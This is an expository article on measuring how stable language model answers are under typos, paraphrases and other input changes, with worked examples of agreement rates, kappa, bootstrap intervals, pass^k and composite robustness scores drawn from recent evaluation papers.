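# Measuring the stability of language model outputs under changed input, and validating composite reliability scores

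## Output stability, accuracy and the sources of variation

A language model is a program that continues a given text piece by piece. Researchers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. This accuracy is measured with only one wording of each question. Real users word questions differently and make spelling mistakes, which may change the model's answer. Output stability is the degree to which the answer stays the same under such changes.

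Take an invented example, a multiple-choice question with the options (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) carbon dioxide and (D) argon.

| Form | Question | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere? | B (right) |
| Misspelled | Wich gas maeks up most of the Earth's atmosphre? | B (right) |
| Reworded | Of all the gases in the air around the Earth, which one is there the most of? | A (wrong) |

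This model would get full marks on a benchmark that contained only the first row. The other two rows are perturbations, which are deliberate changes to a model's input made to see whether the output changes. Both are meaning-preserving, since the correct answer is still nitrogen. Replacing "most" with "least" would also be a perturbation, but it would change the correct answer to C, so a model that still answered B would be stable but wrong.

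Over a whole benchmark, clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on the unaltered questions, and perturbed accuracy is the share on the altered ones. Most papers on misspelling measure damage as the first minus the second, according to the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025). This difference can hide changes in individual answers because gains and losses cancel. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in the original form and 70 right in the altered form. It may have lost ten correct answers and gained none, or it may have lost thirty and gained twenty, in which case half the questions switched between right and wrong.

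This happens in practice. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put paraphrased questions to 13 models and found that average accuracy usually moved by no more than five points. One small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, scored 16.9% on the TruthfulQA benchmark with the original wordings and 16.9% again when they took the majority result across paraphrases. Yet for 23% of the questions the majority result differed from the original one. (Their grading had three labels, correct, incorrect and not attempted, so some of that movement may run between wrong answers and non-answers.)

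It is difficult to establish that a changed input has kept its meaning. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a formal approach that admits every input within some distance of the original, which makes the choice of distance the main difficulty. Counting substituted tokens (words or pieces of words) works for a swapped word but not for a typo that adds or drops a token, so a second distance compares numerical representations of the two texts. Faghih and colleagues instead required both a language model and a separate entailment classifier to accept each paraphrase. Human annotators then disagreed with the automatic verdict on about 8% of the pairs they examined from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An apparent failure on such a pair could be a correct answer to a slightly different question.

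### Stable answers can be wrong

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested factual recall and included a simple baseline that always gives the most common answer for each type of fact, such as the network that first aired a programme. Rewording a question never changes the baseline's answer, so it is 100% consistent, but it is right only 23.1% of the time. The language model BERT-large was consistent on 61.1% of paraphrase pairs and right on 48.1% of questions, so ranking by consistency alone would put the less accurate baseline first.

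*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) describes a question about a pregnant patient with suspected Lyme disease on which two related models made the same mistake. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, Llama3-8B changed its answer, but Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. Shuffling alone would have exposed the first model's guesswork but made the second model look more reliable. Only a check against outside medical knowledge would have caught the second model's error.

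The same study shows that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how stable their answers are. On the Med-HALT benchmark, from which that question comes, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both score about 35%. Reordering the options changes Llama2-13B-Chat's answer on 60.5% of the questions and Llama3-8B-Instruct's on 31.0%.

Some definitions of robustness also ignore accuracy by design. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) treats a model as robust when its score on each original question is close to its average score on that question's altered versions. A model that gets every version of a question wrong therefore counts as perfectly robust on that question. This definition is sensible as long as readers don't treat the result as a measure of quality.

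A composite score combines several measures into one number, here accuracy and some measure of stability. Its appeal is that neither measure is enough alone. Whether the combination is any better depends on the method of combining them and on what the stability measure actually captures.

### Four reasons why two outputs differ

In the invented example, the answer changed from B to A when the wording changed. The model might have answered A on a second try at the original question, so the new wording may not have caused the change.

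The first source of random variation is sampling. At each step a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives B a probability of 60% and A 40%, two runs of the same question will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing at random, which is called greedy decoding. Fixing the seed of the random number generator, which determines its sequence of draws, also removes the variation from sampling.

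*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the same prompt at temperature zero can produce different text when it runs alone and when it runs alongside other requests. The differences affect the final parsed answers as well as the raw text. Much evaluation software wrongly assumes that output at temperature zero is identical across runs.

Rounding can cause a model to answer the same question differently. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. If the two fours are added first, the total is 1008, which rounds to 1010. *LLM-42* (2026) explains how this affects users. A server groups incoming requests into batches to keep its processors busy, and the order of addition in the low-level arithmetic routines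 depends on the size of the input. The same question can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on which other requests arrived with it. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is picked, and the model bases everything it writes afterwards on that token.

This variation need not involve any randomness. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises an argument by He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that each routine can give exactly repeatable results for a fixed batch shape. Users see variation because they do not control the batch. The company developed routines whose results do not depend on batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that these routines produced identical output over 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B, but that the first version reduced throughput by roughly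 61.5%; developers of the serving framework SGLang later reduced the overhead to about 34%. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving frameworks have begun to adopt such routines, and cites evidence that the number and type of processors can also change a model's answers under greedy decoding.

Even sending requests one at a time does not guarantee repeatable outputs. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests this way and studied the variation that remained when a server reused stored calculations from an earlier prompt. Reuse changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which changes the arithmetic.

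The third source of variation is the changed input. This is normally the one an experimenter wants to measure, but its effect can be observed only in combination with the others. Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding so that they could attribute differences to the model rather than to sampling. This controls for random sampling but does not by itself control for batching, especially for the four GPT models in their study, which they accessed through a commercial interface where the provider decides which requests are batched together.

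A direct control is to send exactly the same input twice and measure the repeat agreement, the share of pairs with the same answer. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did this with judge models, which are language models that grade the output of other models. Each item went to the same judge four times, twice under one instruction and then twice under a reworded version. Disagreement between identical requests cannot come from wording, so it shows how much of the disagreement between differently worded requests can be explained without the change in wording.

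The last source of variation is answer extraction, which happens outside the model. A person, or more often a script, has to convert the model's reply into "A" or "B". Suppose the model replies "A large majority of the air is nitrogen, so B". A script that takes the first standalone capital letter records A and scores a correct answer as wrong. If the model replies only "B" to the misspelled version of the question, the script also records a change of answer where there was none. Scripts can also overstate stability, for instance by giving two different unreadable replies the same label and counting them as agreement.

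Researchers dispute how much of the published instability comes from the way answers are scored. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, Hua and co-workers attribute much of the sensitivity to wording in the literature to rigid answer matching and to scoring by the probabilities of fixed answer texts. As a precaution, Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded refusals separately from malformed output. In one of their tests, where a Claude Sonnet judge chose the more relevant of two passages, refusals came to 24.7% and malformed replies to 22.4%. Counting these together would hide two different problems. Faghih and colleagues, who graded free-text answers to factual questions, accepted a label only when at least three of four judge models agreed on it. This guards against errors peculiar to one judge, although all four can make the same mistake.

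### Confidence intervals and repeated questions

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its makers could have written, and a different sample would have produced a slightly different score. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range around the score. If researchers drew many benchmarks from the same pool and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a model that gets 70 of 100 independent questions right, the 95% interval runs from roughly 61% to 79%.

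A textbook formula gives the confidence interval for simple accuracy. For ratios, differences and composite scores, the formula may be awkward or missing, and the bootstrap is a common substitute. It uses the benchmark as a stand-in for the pool of possible questions. From 100 questions, the computer draws 100 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then computes the score on this new set. After a few thousand rounds, it discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the scores, and the range of the remaining scores is the 95% confidence interval.

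This works only if the computer draws whole questions, each with all its variants, rather than individual answers. Suppose a researcher writes ten variants of each of the 100 questions and collects 1,000 answers, 700 of them correct. Treating the answers as independent gives an interval of about 67% to 73%. But a model that cannot name the main gas in the atmosphere will probably fail on most variants of that question. In the extreme case, where all ten variants always succeed or fail together, the extra 900 answers add no information about accuracy, and the correct interval is still 61% to 79%. Real data fall somewhere between these extremes. With a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same question, the 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 180 independent ones.

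The cluster bootstrap handles this by drawing whole questions, each with all its variants and repeats. This also keeps the original and altered forms together, which matters when estimating the difference between them. Bellibatlu and colleagues computed their intervals this way, with 2,000 resamples. Some of their items appeared in two orders and were also repeated, so drawing single rows would have understated the uncertainty.

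The same reasoning applies to models. The researchers used 25 judges from eight vendors, and seven of the judges came from one vendor. Models from the same vendor share training data and methods, so finding the same weakness in all seven does not count as seven independent results. When the researchers grouped judges by vendor and corrected for testing four tasks, the effect of rewording exceeded their threshold for practical importance on two of the tasks. Without the grouping, it would have exceeded the threshold on all four.

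### Where the measures came from

Much of the vocabulary predates today's chat models. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted a software-testing technique that compares two outputs of a program with each other instead of with a known correct output. Their toolkit, CheckList, includes invariance tests, which make a change that should not affect the label and count how often the prediction changes. Swapping two neighbouring characters changed the predictions of five sentiment classifiers, three of them commercial, in 3.8% to 10.4% of cases. Because the tests don't need correct labels, they are easy to run on new text, but they don't show whether a stable answer is right.

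A year later Elazar and colleagues applied the idea to facts. They wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, so that "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" should lead to the same network, and measured how often pairs of patterns gave the same prediction. They treated consistency and correctness as separate objectives, but they also reported a stricter measure that is an early example of combining accuracy and stability in one number. It credits a fact only if every pattern for it yields the right answer, and BERT-large's score fell from 48.1% to 29.5% under this measure.

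*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 models and reported robustness as a standard measure alongside accuracy, calibration, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. It defined robustness as worst-case accuracy over a set of perturbations such as typos. Robustness correlated strongly with ordinary accuracy, partly because both measures count correct answers, but there were some large exceptions. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, but dropped from 72.6% to 38.9% under perturbation.

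With separate columns, readers can see that drop and decide how much it matters, whereas the designer of a composite score decides for them in advance. This raises two questions. The first is how to measure stability without mistaking sampling noise, variation in server arithmetic or errors in extracting answers for effects of the input. The second is when a higher score that includes stability is evidence of a better model.

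## Formulas for measuring stability

Most stability measures start from a grid of answers, with one row for each question and one column for each wording. The invented grid below shows a model's answers to ten multiple-choice questions with four options each. W1 is the original wording, W2 to W5 are variants with the same meaning, and a cross marks a wrong answer.

| Question | Correct answer | W1 | W2 | W3 | W4 | W5 |
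|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| 4 | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| 5 | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| 6 | D | D | D | D | D | B ✗ |
| 7 | C | C | C | A ✗ | A ✗ | C |
| 8 | B | B | A ✗ | B | A ✗ | D ✗ |
| 9 | A | C ✗ | A | C ✗ | C ✗ | A |
| 10 | D | B ✗ | B ✗ | B ✗ | C ✗ | B ✗ |
| Accuracy | | 80% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 70% |

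Clean accuracy is 80%. Perturbed accuracy, taken over the 40 answers to altered questions, is 70%.

### Agreement and flip rate

The agreement rate is the number of pairs with the same answer divided by the total number of pairs. Pairing each altered wording with the original gives 40 pairs in the grid. The letters match in 31 of them, so the agreement rate is 77.5% and the flip rate is 22.5%. Pairing every wording with every other gives ten pairs per question, and 72 of the 100 match. The first method shows how well the published wording represents the others, while the second treats all wordings equally. An agreement rate is hard to interpret unless the paper states which wordings it paired.

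Agreement is also high when a model repeats the same error, as with the four wrong Bs on question 10. This matters most on hard benchmarks. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) sampled models repeatedly on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and measured the share of samples that gave the majority answer. For the most consistent frontier model, this share was at least 0.8 on 77% of the entries, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those.

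Some studies check only whether two answers are both right or both wrong. Question 10 then counts as perfectly stable, because B and C are both wrong, and the all-pairs agreement rises from 72% to 78%.

Faghih and colleagues define "flip rate" more narrowly, as how often the majority result over all wordings of a question is wrong when the original answer was right. In the grid, eight questions have a correct original answer and this happens only for question 8, so their flip rate is 12.5%. For their mismatch rate, they divide by all ten questions, which gives 10%. They also count the questions on which at least two wordings get different results, which is 40% here if each result is scored only as right or wrong.

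### Agreement corrected for chance

Two models that guess at random among four options agree a quarter of the time. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that chance agreement becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1. Raw rates from different formats are not comparable, so the study uses a chance level of 1/2 for yes-or-no judgments and 1/4 or 1/5 for its multiple-choice tests. With a chance level of 1/4, the grid's 77.5% agreement with the original becomes (0.775 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.70.

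Cohen's kappa estimates the chance level from the answers instead of from the number of options. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), which uses it to compare two graders, gives the standard formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement two independent sets of answers would reach if each label kept its observed frequency. W1 and W2 agree on eight of ten questions. Their expected agreement is 24%, calculated from the frequencies of the four letters in the two columns, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.74.

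Kappa is much lower if its labels are right and wrong instead of the answer letters. Both columns are 80% correct, so even if their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. Observed agreement is again 80%, which gives a kappa of 0.375. The columns share one error, on question 10, but the model lost question 8 and gained question 9. Kappa on letters is higher because it counts knowing the same correct answers under both wordings as agreement beyond chance. Using right and wrong removes most of that effect and measures whether the errors fall on the same questions.

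Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret this second version as a probability of copying. Suppose each result for W2 copies the corresponding result for W1 with some probability and is otherwise a random draw with the same accuracy. Kappa then equals that probability, so a kappa of 0.375 corresponds to copying 37.5% of the results.

This reading holds only when the two accuracies are equal. W1 and W4 are 80% and 60% correct, so they must differ on at least two of the ten questions. They differ on exactly two, the minimum, yet kappa is only 0.545. Klein and colleagues also point out that kappa is undefined when both sets are perfect and is always zero when exactly one is. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval for kappa still spanned about 0.2 with 400 trials, so a kappa from ten questions does little more than illustrate the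 arithmetic.

### Accuracy range, worst-case accuracy and retention

The accuracy range is the highest accuracy of any wording minus the lowest, here 80% − 60% = 20 points. It is small when the model gets about the same number of questions right with each wording, even if they are different questions. For example, the range between W1 and W2 is zero, although two questions switched between right and wrong.

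Worst-case accuracy can mean the accuracy under the worst wording, which is 60%. It can also mean the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every wording, which is 50% because only the first five questions qualify. The second measure is stricter because the worst wording may differ from one question to the next. Elazar and colleagues used this kind of measure for facts. Unlike agreement, it does not count stable errors as successes.

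Faghih and colleagues report the all-correct share as "reliable capability" and compare it with "maximum capability", the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Maximum capability is 90% in the grid, because question 10 is the only one never answered correctly. They call the difference the reliability gap, which is 40 points here.

The retention ratio is perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy, for example 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875. Because it compares averages, it too misses gains and losses that cancel out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching a database. The paper caps the ratio at 1, so an agent that does better on reworded instructions gets no extra credit.

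Capping the ratio at 1 can lower the average even when rewording has no effect. Suppose random variation alone gives a ratio of 1.05 on one benchmark and 0.95 on another. The average is 1 without the cap and 0.975 with it, so an unaffected agent appears to have lost 2.5% of its accuracy.

### Why agreement rises with accuracy

Suppose a model answers question *i* correctly with probability pᵢ under any wording, and each attempt is independent of the others. Wording then has no effect at all. Two attempts are both right with probability pᵢ² and both wrong with probability (1 − pᵢ)². Adding these and averaging over the questions gives:

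expected agreement in correctness = 1 − 2 × the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If every question has the same probability, this depends only on accuracy.

| Accuracy | Expected agreement in correctness | All correct over 5 wordings | All correct over 10 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.68 | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.82 | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 0.905 | 77% | 60% |

Raising accuracy from 80% to 95% therefore adds more than 22 points of agreement, even if the developer does nothing to reduce sensitivity to wording. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares the errors of vision models with those of people, gives the same value of 0.905 for two independent observers who are each 95% accurate. Independent observers with 71.9% accuracy, the average for one of its human panels, would still agree on 60% of the items.

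In practice, questions vary in difficulty. If *a* is the average accuracy, the formula becomes 1 − 2a(1 − a) plus twice the variance of the pᵢ. The values in the table are therefore the lowest the formula allows at each level of accuracy, and agreement reaches 1 when the model always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong. In the grid, average accuracy over all five wordings is 72%, which would give about 60% agreement if every question were equally hard. The actual agreement is 78%, because the model gets five questions right under every wording and one wrong under every wording.

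Kappa computed on whether answers are right or wrong removes the agreement that comes from average accuracy. Under the same assumptions, it equals the variance of the pᵢ divided by a(1 − a), so it measures how unevenly errors are spread across questions. This can produce rankings that most users would disagree with. A model with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly has a kappa of zero, while one that always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong has a kappa of one.

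Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of an agent's results by running each task several times and averaging (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the task's observed success rate. This formula equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), or twice the probability that two independent runs with success rate p agree, minus one. They describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, and an agent that fails every run of every task does score a perfect 1. But the score can still change with accuracy. If every task has the same success rate, it rises from 0.36 at 80% accuracy to 0.81 at 95%.

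The number of runs also affects this score. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score zero, and with very many runs it would. With five runs per task, it scores 0.20 on average, because five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures.

Task difficulty makes it harder to use consistency as a sign of correctness. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models repeatedly on the same tasks and counted the different sequences of actions each model took. Accuracy was 82–87% on tasks with at most two sequences and 41–65% on tasks with four or more. Part of this gap arises because easy tasks produce both consistent behaviour and correct answers. Among hard tasks, three of the four models were more accurate on those where they behaved less consistently.

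### How the number of wordings affects the score

The values in the all-correct columns of the table above fall quickly because each added wording is another chance to fail. A model that is right 95% of the time under each of five independent wordings gets all five right with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. With ten wordings, this drops to 60%, even though the model is the same. All-correct scores can therefore be compared fairly only if they are based on the same number of wordings.

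The all-correct score falls less when failures cluster on the same questions. If the model answers the same 95% of questions correctly under every wording and always gets the rest wrong, the score stays at 95% for any number of wordings. Real scores should lie between the two cases unless some wordings are harder than others.

Research on agents has the same problem with repeated runs. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The k in the name shows that the score depends on the number of runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the paper that introduced pass^k also supplied an unbiased estimator. With more than k results per question, a researcher can calculate the share of all possible sets of k results in which every result is correct. For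 the grid, this gives 72% for one wording, 61% for two, 55% for three, 52% for four and 50% for five. Two studies with different numbers of wordings can then report scores for the same k.

This adjustment would also help within a single study. Faghih and colleagues discard paraphrases that fail their checks on meaning, so the number of wordings differs from question to question. A question with three remaining wordings is easier to answer correctly in every wording than one with ten.

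Any-correct scores move in the opposite direction. A model that guesses at random among four options will be right at least once in five attempts with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, so "maximum capability" on a multiple-choice test could be high without any hidden knowledge. Faghih and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because their questions require free-text answers, which are much harder to guess.

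The accuracy range and the accuracy of the worst wording also depend on the number of wordings. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly under every wording, its accuracy on a single wording varies by chance with a standard deviation of four percentage points. Under a normal approximation, the range averages about nine points over five wordings and twelve over ten. The lowest accuracy averages about 75% over five wordings and 74% over ten. A nine-point range therefore doesn't show that wording matters until chance variation has been ruled out.

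### Models close to chance

A model that guesses among four options gets about 25% right on both the original and the altered questions. Its retention ratio is about 1, the best possible value under the capped version, because its accuracy was already at chance level before the questions were altered.

The same floor affects models that can answer only a few questions without guessing. Suppose each model can answer some questions and guesses on the rest, and a perturbation halves the number it can answer without guessing.

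| Answers known before | Clean accuracy | Answers known after | Perturbed accuracy | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 40% | 55% | 0.65 |
| 20% | 40% | 10% | 32.5% | 0.81 |
| 4% | 28% | 2% | 26.5% | 0.95 |

The weakest model looks the most robust, although all three lost the same proportion of their above-chance accuracy. Subtracting the 25% chance level from both accuracies before dividing gives 0.5 in every row. This correction becomes unreliable when clean accuracy is barely above chance, because it then divides one small, noisy number by another.

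Free-text questions pose a different problem because their accuracy floor is near zero. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Faghih and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 8B answered 0.9% correctly in the original wording and 1.0% on average over all wordings. Dividing the average by the original gives a ratio above 1. GPT-4.1 went from 38.3% to 37.4%, a ratio of 0.98. These ratios are poor evidence that the Llama model is more robust, because 0.9% of the 1,129 questions is only about ten correct answers.

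### When answers and probabilities disagree

All the measures so far use final answers. If a researcher can see the probabilities behind them, the Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far two probability distributions p and q differ. It compares each with their average, m = (p + q) / 2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m)

The sums run over all possible answers. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The grid contains only the chosen letters, which is equivalent to giving each one a probability of 100%. The divergence is therefore 0 for each matching pair and 1 for every other pair, so the average divergence from the original is 22.5%, equal to the flip rate. The measure adds information beyond the flip rate only when the underlying probabilities are known.

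A count of changed answers can include a small shift in probability and leave out a much larger one. Suppose that on question 8 the model gave B a probability of 52% and A 48% under W1, and the reverse under W2. The answer changes, but the divergence is only 0.001. Suppose also that on question 1 the probability of B falls from 99% to 55% and that of A rises by the same amount. The answer stays the same, but the divergence is 0.24, about 200 times larger.

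Rabanser and colleagues apply this divergence to agents' actions by comparing how often the agent used each type of action in each pair of runs. Two runs with the same actions in a different order count as identical, so they add a separate measure based on the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other.

The doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* defines one measure of each kind. R_class, the measure for final outputs, is the average score over inputs, where an input scores 1 if no allowed change to it alters the output and 0 otherwise. If the four altered wordings were the only allowed changes, R_class for the grid would be 50%, since only questions 1 to 5 keep the same letter throughout. Normally there are far more allowed changes than anyone can test. Any failure found by testing a few of them is real, but others may be missed,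 so the resulting estimate tends to be too high.

R_stab compares probabilities over a whole reply. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the original input with greedy decoding, and this answer becomes the reference reply.
2. At each position in the reference reply, the researcher records the probabilities for the next token, once after the original input and once after the altered input. The preceding part of the reference reply is the same in both cases.
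3. The researcher computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence at each position and averages over the reply.
4. The largest average over all allowed changes, subtracted from 1, is the score for that input. R_stab is the mean over inputs.

Holding the reply fixed prevents one early difference from affecting every later comparison. It also makes the score depend on which reply is the reference, so using the altered input's reply instead would generally give a different number. According to the thesis, models are comparable only under the same protocol.

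The two measures can also disagree because R_stab averages over the whole reply. If an altered input changes only the final letter of a 200-token explanation, from certainty about B to certainty about A, the divergence is 1 at that position and 0 at the other 199. R_stab is 0.995, although the answer has become wrong and R_class is 0. R_stab can also fall while R_class stays the same, since a model may shift its probabilities throughout a reply without changing any chosen token.

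The thesis proves that the success rate of attacks is at most 1 − R_class, provided that the attacks use only the allowed changes and the model never gives a harmful output to the original inputs. The limit holds because an attack can then succeed only by changing the output. The thesis offers no equivalent limit for R_stab and leaves finding one as an open problem.

The thesis compares the two measures in a small experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, using 20 prompts with five slight alterations each, such as changed punctuation or an inserted word. The estimate of R_stab was 0.115, and the full text of the reply stayed the same for 5% of the alterations. It treats these results as consistent with its hypothesis that R_stab is at least as high as R_class in practice.

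The evidence is weak. The standard deviation across prompts was 0.139, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the R_stab estimate runs from 0.05 to 0.18. The model also wrote each reply independently, because the interface did not allow a fixed reference. Once two replies differ by one word, the score compares unrelated parts of a sentence at later positions, which may account for much of the low score. Only the 20 most likely tokens were available at each position, which should raise the estimate, according to the thesis. Requiring identical text is a strict test, since a harmless synonym counts as a change. Neither number measures how often the meaning of the reply changed.

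Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, split the model's score for the correct answer into contributions from groups of words. They calculate these contributions by masking different combinations of words and recording how the score changes. In one example, they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template around a question about which animal does not lay eggs. The joint contribution of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

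Qin and colleagues count a contribution to the model's score as unstable if it changes sign, more than doubles or falls by more than half. In their example cases, 60–80% of the important contributions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. They conclude that comparing outputs misses much of a model's instability. This fairly describes the model's internals, but its practical meaning is less clear because the contributions are added together. Large movements in opposite directions can cancel and leave the answer just as secure as before.

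### Weighting by the amount of changed text

The measures above treat a missing comma and a completely rewritten question as equal perturbations. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, gives more weight to larger changes. The magnitude of a change is 1 − 2M / T, where M is the number of characters that match between the two texts and T is their combined length. Her Stability score is then:

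Stability = sum of (correctness × magnitude) / sum of magnitudes

In most of her tests, correctness is 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 if it does not, so the score is a weighted accuracy. It does not compare the model's answers with each other, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets zero.

Suppose the changes in the grid have magnitudes of 0.1 for W2, 0.2 for W3, 0.3 for W4 and 0.4 for W5. Stability is then 68%, below the unweighted perturbed accuracy of 70%. If the magnitudes were reversed, the same answers would give 72%. Golsefid interprets a Stability below accuracy as a sign that the model fails on the stronger perturbations.

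That interpretation assumes that more changed characters make a question harder. In a 200-character problem, one wrong letter has a magnitude of 0.005, while appending 200 characters of irrelevant text has a magnitude of 0.33. The padded version thus counts 67 times as much as the misspelled one, even though it still contains the whole original problem. If the problem consists of two equally long sentences, swapping them has a magnitude of 0.5, because the matching method cannot line up both at once.

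The assumption is plausible within one type of perturbation, since a text with twenty typos is probably harder to read than one with two, but it is doubtful across types. In Golsefid's results, the small model phi4-mini scored higher on problems with extra padding (0.776) than on the unaltered problems (0.723). She sets the severity level of contradictory instructions by how explicit the contradiction is, but the Stability formula still weights those tests by changed characters.

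Her other measure, the Collapse Point, is the lowest severity level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's clean accuracy. Clean accuracy in the grid is 80%, so the threshold is 0.8 × 80% = 64%. If W2 to W5 are levels 1 to 4, the Collapse Point is level 3, where accuracy is 60%. Accuracy can recover at a higher severity level, as it does here, reaching 70% at level 4. With only ten questions, the Collapse Point can also depend on a single answer. If the model had got question 7 right under W4, there would have been no Collapse Point.

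Golsefid sets the threshold relative to each model's clean accuracy so that strong and weak models are comparable, but the allowed loss still differs in absolute terms. OpenAI's o4-mini, with a clean accuracy of 98%, has to lose 19.6 points before it collapses, while phi4-mini has to lose only 14.5. On a four-option test, weak models would have the advantage instead, because guessing gives an accuracy of about 25%. A model with a clean accuracy of 30% would have a threshold of 24%, so its accuracy could fall to chance without counting as a collapse, apart from random variation.

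## Experiments with noisy, reworded and adversarial input

All of these formulas assume that a set of altered questions already exists. Researchers have to produce thousands of these questions, usually with the help of a language model, and badly made ones can make a stable model appear unstable.

### Making the altered inputs

The simplest perturbation is character noise, in which a program alters each character with a fixed probability by deleting it, doubling it, swapping it with its neighbour or replacing it with another letter. Even at a low rate of 5% per character, a five-letter word stays intact with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, so almost a quarter of such words end up misspelled. A misspelled word also splits into different tokens from the correct one. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) mention this in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* as a plausible reason why typos lower accuracy.

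Golsefid controlled the amount of noise differently. She had a language model write the noisy versions, then measured how much of the text had changed. If she asked for severity level 3 and the result measured as level 2, she recorded it as level 2.

Researchers now mostly create paraphrases by asking a language model to rewrite the question. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five versions of each question. An older method, back-translation, uses software to translate a sentence into another language and back, which usually changes the wording. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) describe how Ribeiro and co-workers used back-translation in 2018 to develop general replacement rules, such as changing "What" before a noun to "Which".

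Kostić and colleagues separated changes of vocabulary from changes of grammar. To change the vocabulary, they had Llama-3.3-70B replace words with synonyms. To change the grammar, they used a parser to identify the subject, object and other parts of each sentence, and fixed rules to determine which transformations were possible, such as active to passive. The same model then applied one of these transformations.

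All these methods alter the question itself. Another approach is to keep the question the same and reword the instruction around it. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) applied the same ten instructions to every question in a benchmark.

Adversarial substitution is a search for wording that makes the model fail. A typical attack works as follows:

1. The attacker removes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in its answer falls.
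2. Starting with the most influential word, the attacker tries synonyms that a similarity measure accepts as close in meaning.
3. The search stops when the answer changes or the attacker runs out of words.

According to Alkaeed and colleagues, Jin and co-workers cut BERT's accuracy by a factor of five to seven this way. But this result also depends on how long the attacker searches. If each harmless substitution had an independent 2% chance of changing the answer, an attacker who tried 50 of them would succeed 64% of the time. A successful attack therefore shows that a bad wording exists, but gives little information about how often an ordinary user would hit on one. None of the large experiments below uses such a search.

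### Checking that the meaning has survived

A paraphrasing model can change a question's meaning, for example by turning "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?" into "Which gas in the Earth's atmosphere matters most?" If a model switches its answer from nitrogen to oxygen, the new answer fits the new question, but the scoring script marks it wrong and records a change of answer. The script also counts a model as stable if it ignores the new wording and repeats nitrogen.

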